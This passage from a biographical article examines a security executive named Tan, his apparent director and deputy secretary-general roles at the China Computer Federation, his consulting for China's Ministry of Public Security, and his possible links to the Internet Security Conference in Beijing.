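Tan's public roles are harder to date. IEEE TEMS lists him as a director and deputy secretary-general of the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society for computing, and as a consultant for the Ministry of Public Security. The sentence listing these roles begins "before Genius Cyber Tech", which would put the CCF roles before March 2019, but it is loosely worded and he might still have held them after that. "Director" here probably means a member of the society's council. He mentions neither CCF role in his DPtech account, but that proves little because nearly everything he lists there is a company or a partnership.

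The CCF and the ministry had close links in computer security. On 24 September 2019, the society's computer security committee elected Yu Rui, deputy director of one of the ministry's research institutes, as its head, according to 环球网's *360周鸿祎当选中国计算机学会安全专委会副主任* (2019). Zhou became one of three deputy heads, and another came from a second ministry institute. The committee aims to bring companies, universities and researchers together. Tan was not among those elected, and he may have had nothing to do with this committee, since his CCF posts were in the society as a whole.

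Even less is known about his work for the ministry. No source describes what he advised on or whether the ministry paid him. Its cybersecurity bureau deals with computer crime and the security standards that organisations must meet, so an engineer from a company with hundreds of millions of users would have been a natural choice as an adviser. He would also have been advising an authority with power over his employer's industry.

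Tan may also have played a part in the Internet Security Conference (ISC) in Beijing, which 360 helped to organise. According to ISC, the conference began in 2013 and had received more than 200,000 visits by its seventh edition in 2019. Six of the seven editions took place while Tan was at 360, and a chief security officer would be an obvious speaker. But Zhou is the only person from 360 whom ISC names among its leaders, and Tan does not appear in the main programme for August 2019, five months after he left the company. The IEEE TEMS biography comes from the website of another 2019 conference, where he was presumably a speaker. He gave interviews during the main forum at Chengdu in 2026, though 石 does not mention a speech.
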